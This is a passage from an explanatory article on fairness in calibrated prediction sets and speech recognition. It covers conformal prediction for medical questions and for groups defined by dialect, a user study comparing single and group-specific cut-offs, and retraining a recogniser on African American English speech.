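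The method met its target in the medical study, but often by including almost every answer option. At a target of 90%, the sets contained on average 63% of the options for Qwen in English and 78% in Arabic. For Jais, they contained 86% and 89%. The method also guarantees its target only on average. Qwen's sets contained the right answer for just 78% of Arabic surgery questions.

Developers can set a separate cut-off for each group so that the prediction sets contain the correct answer equally often across groups. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends this to overlapping groups and uncertain membership. For example, a speaker to whom a classifier assigns a 70% probability of using a dialect could count as 0.7 of a member of that group.

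Cresswell and colleagues found that using a separate cut-off for each group can make people's decisions less equal. They asked 600 people to identify occupations from photos or short biographies, or emotions from actors' voices. Some had no help, while others saw a model's sets of possible answers, made with either one cut-off for all groups or separate cut-offs by age or gender.

In the voice task, sets with one cut-off raised the odds of a right answer by 34% for female actors and 36% for male actors. With separate cut-offs, the odds rose by 43% for female actors and 12% for male actors. The sets then contained the right emotion about equally often for both groups, but the gap in their average size grew from 0.07 emotions to 0.71, and larger sets are less help to the person choosing. Separate cut-offs also gave less equal results than a single one in both of the other tasks. With photos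 of older people, participants did slightly worse than those with no help, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Cresswell and colleagues recommend making the sets about the same size for every group instead. The sets would then miss the right answer more often for the group on which the model is less accurate. That may be acceptable when a person can choose an answer outside the set, as the participants could, but it is riskier if software rejects answers outside it. The study included only one voice task, which used acted emotions and did not compare accents.

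### When only better training data will help

If a recogniser gives a group's right and wrong words the same scores, a developer can look elsewhere for better evidence of errors, for example by training a separate confidence model. But if the recogniser has never learned how a dialect pronounces a word, that model may have no useful evidence to use. Translating a request first may help with written text, but it can't recover words that the recogniser transcribed incorrectly. The remaining option is to train the recogniser on more speech from the group.

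Garg and colleagues tried this with their dialect classifier. Only about one in a thousand recordings in the original training data was AAE from southern US states. They used the classifier and rough locations to pick more than 8 million recordings of likely AAE from a much larger collection, had another model transcribe them, and retrained the recogniser. Its word error rate on AAE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while the rate on mainstream American English stayed at 5.2%, so the relative gap shrank from 25% to about 15%.

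Using only the southern recordings shrank the gap further, to 11%, but mainly because the error rate on mainstream English rose to 5.5%. The error rate on AAE was 6.1%, slightly higher than with all the new data.

The classifier had also selected the test recordings, so the results may not hold for the AAE it fails to detect. The model that transcribed the new training data may also have mistranscribed AAE, in which case retraining would reproduce its errors in the recogniser. The study didn't measure confidence.

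After retraining, developers need to fit the group corrections again. Suppose B's accuracy rises from 72% to 85%, but the recogniser still gives B's words 0.9 and the old curve lowers that to 0.72. B's scores would then be 13 points too low, and people would keep checking words that the recogniser now gets right.
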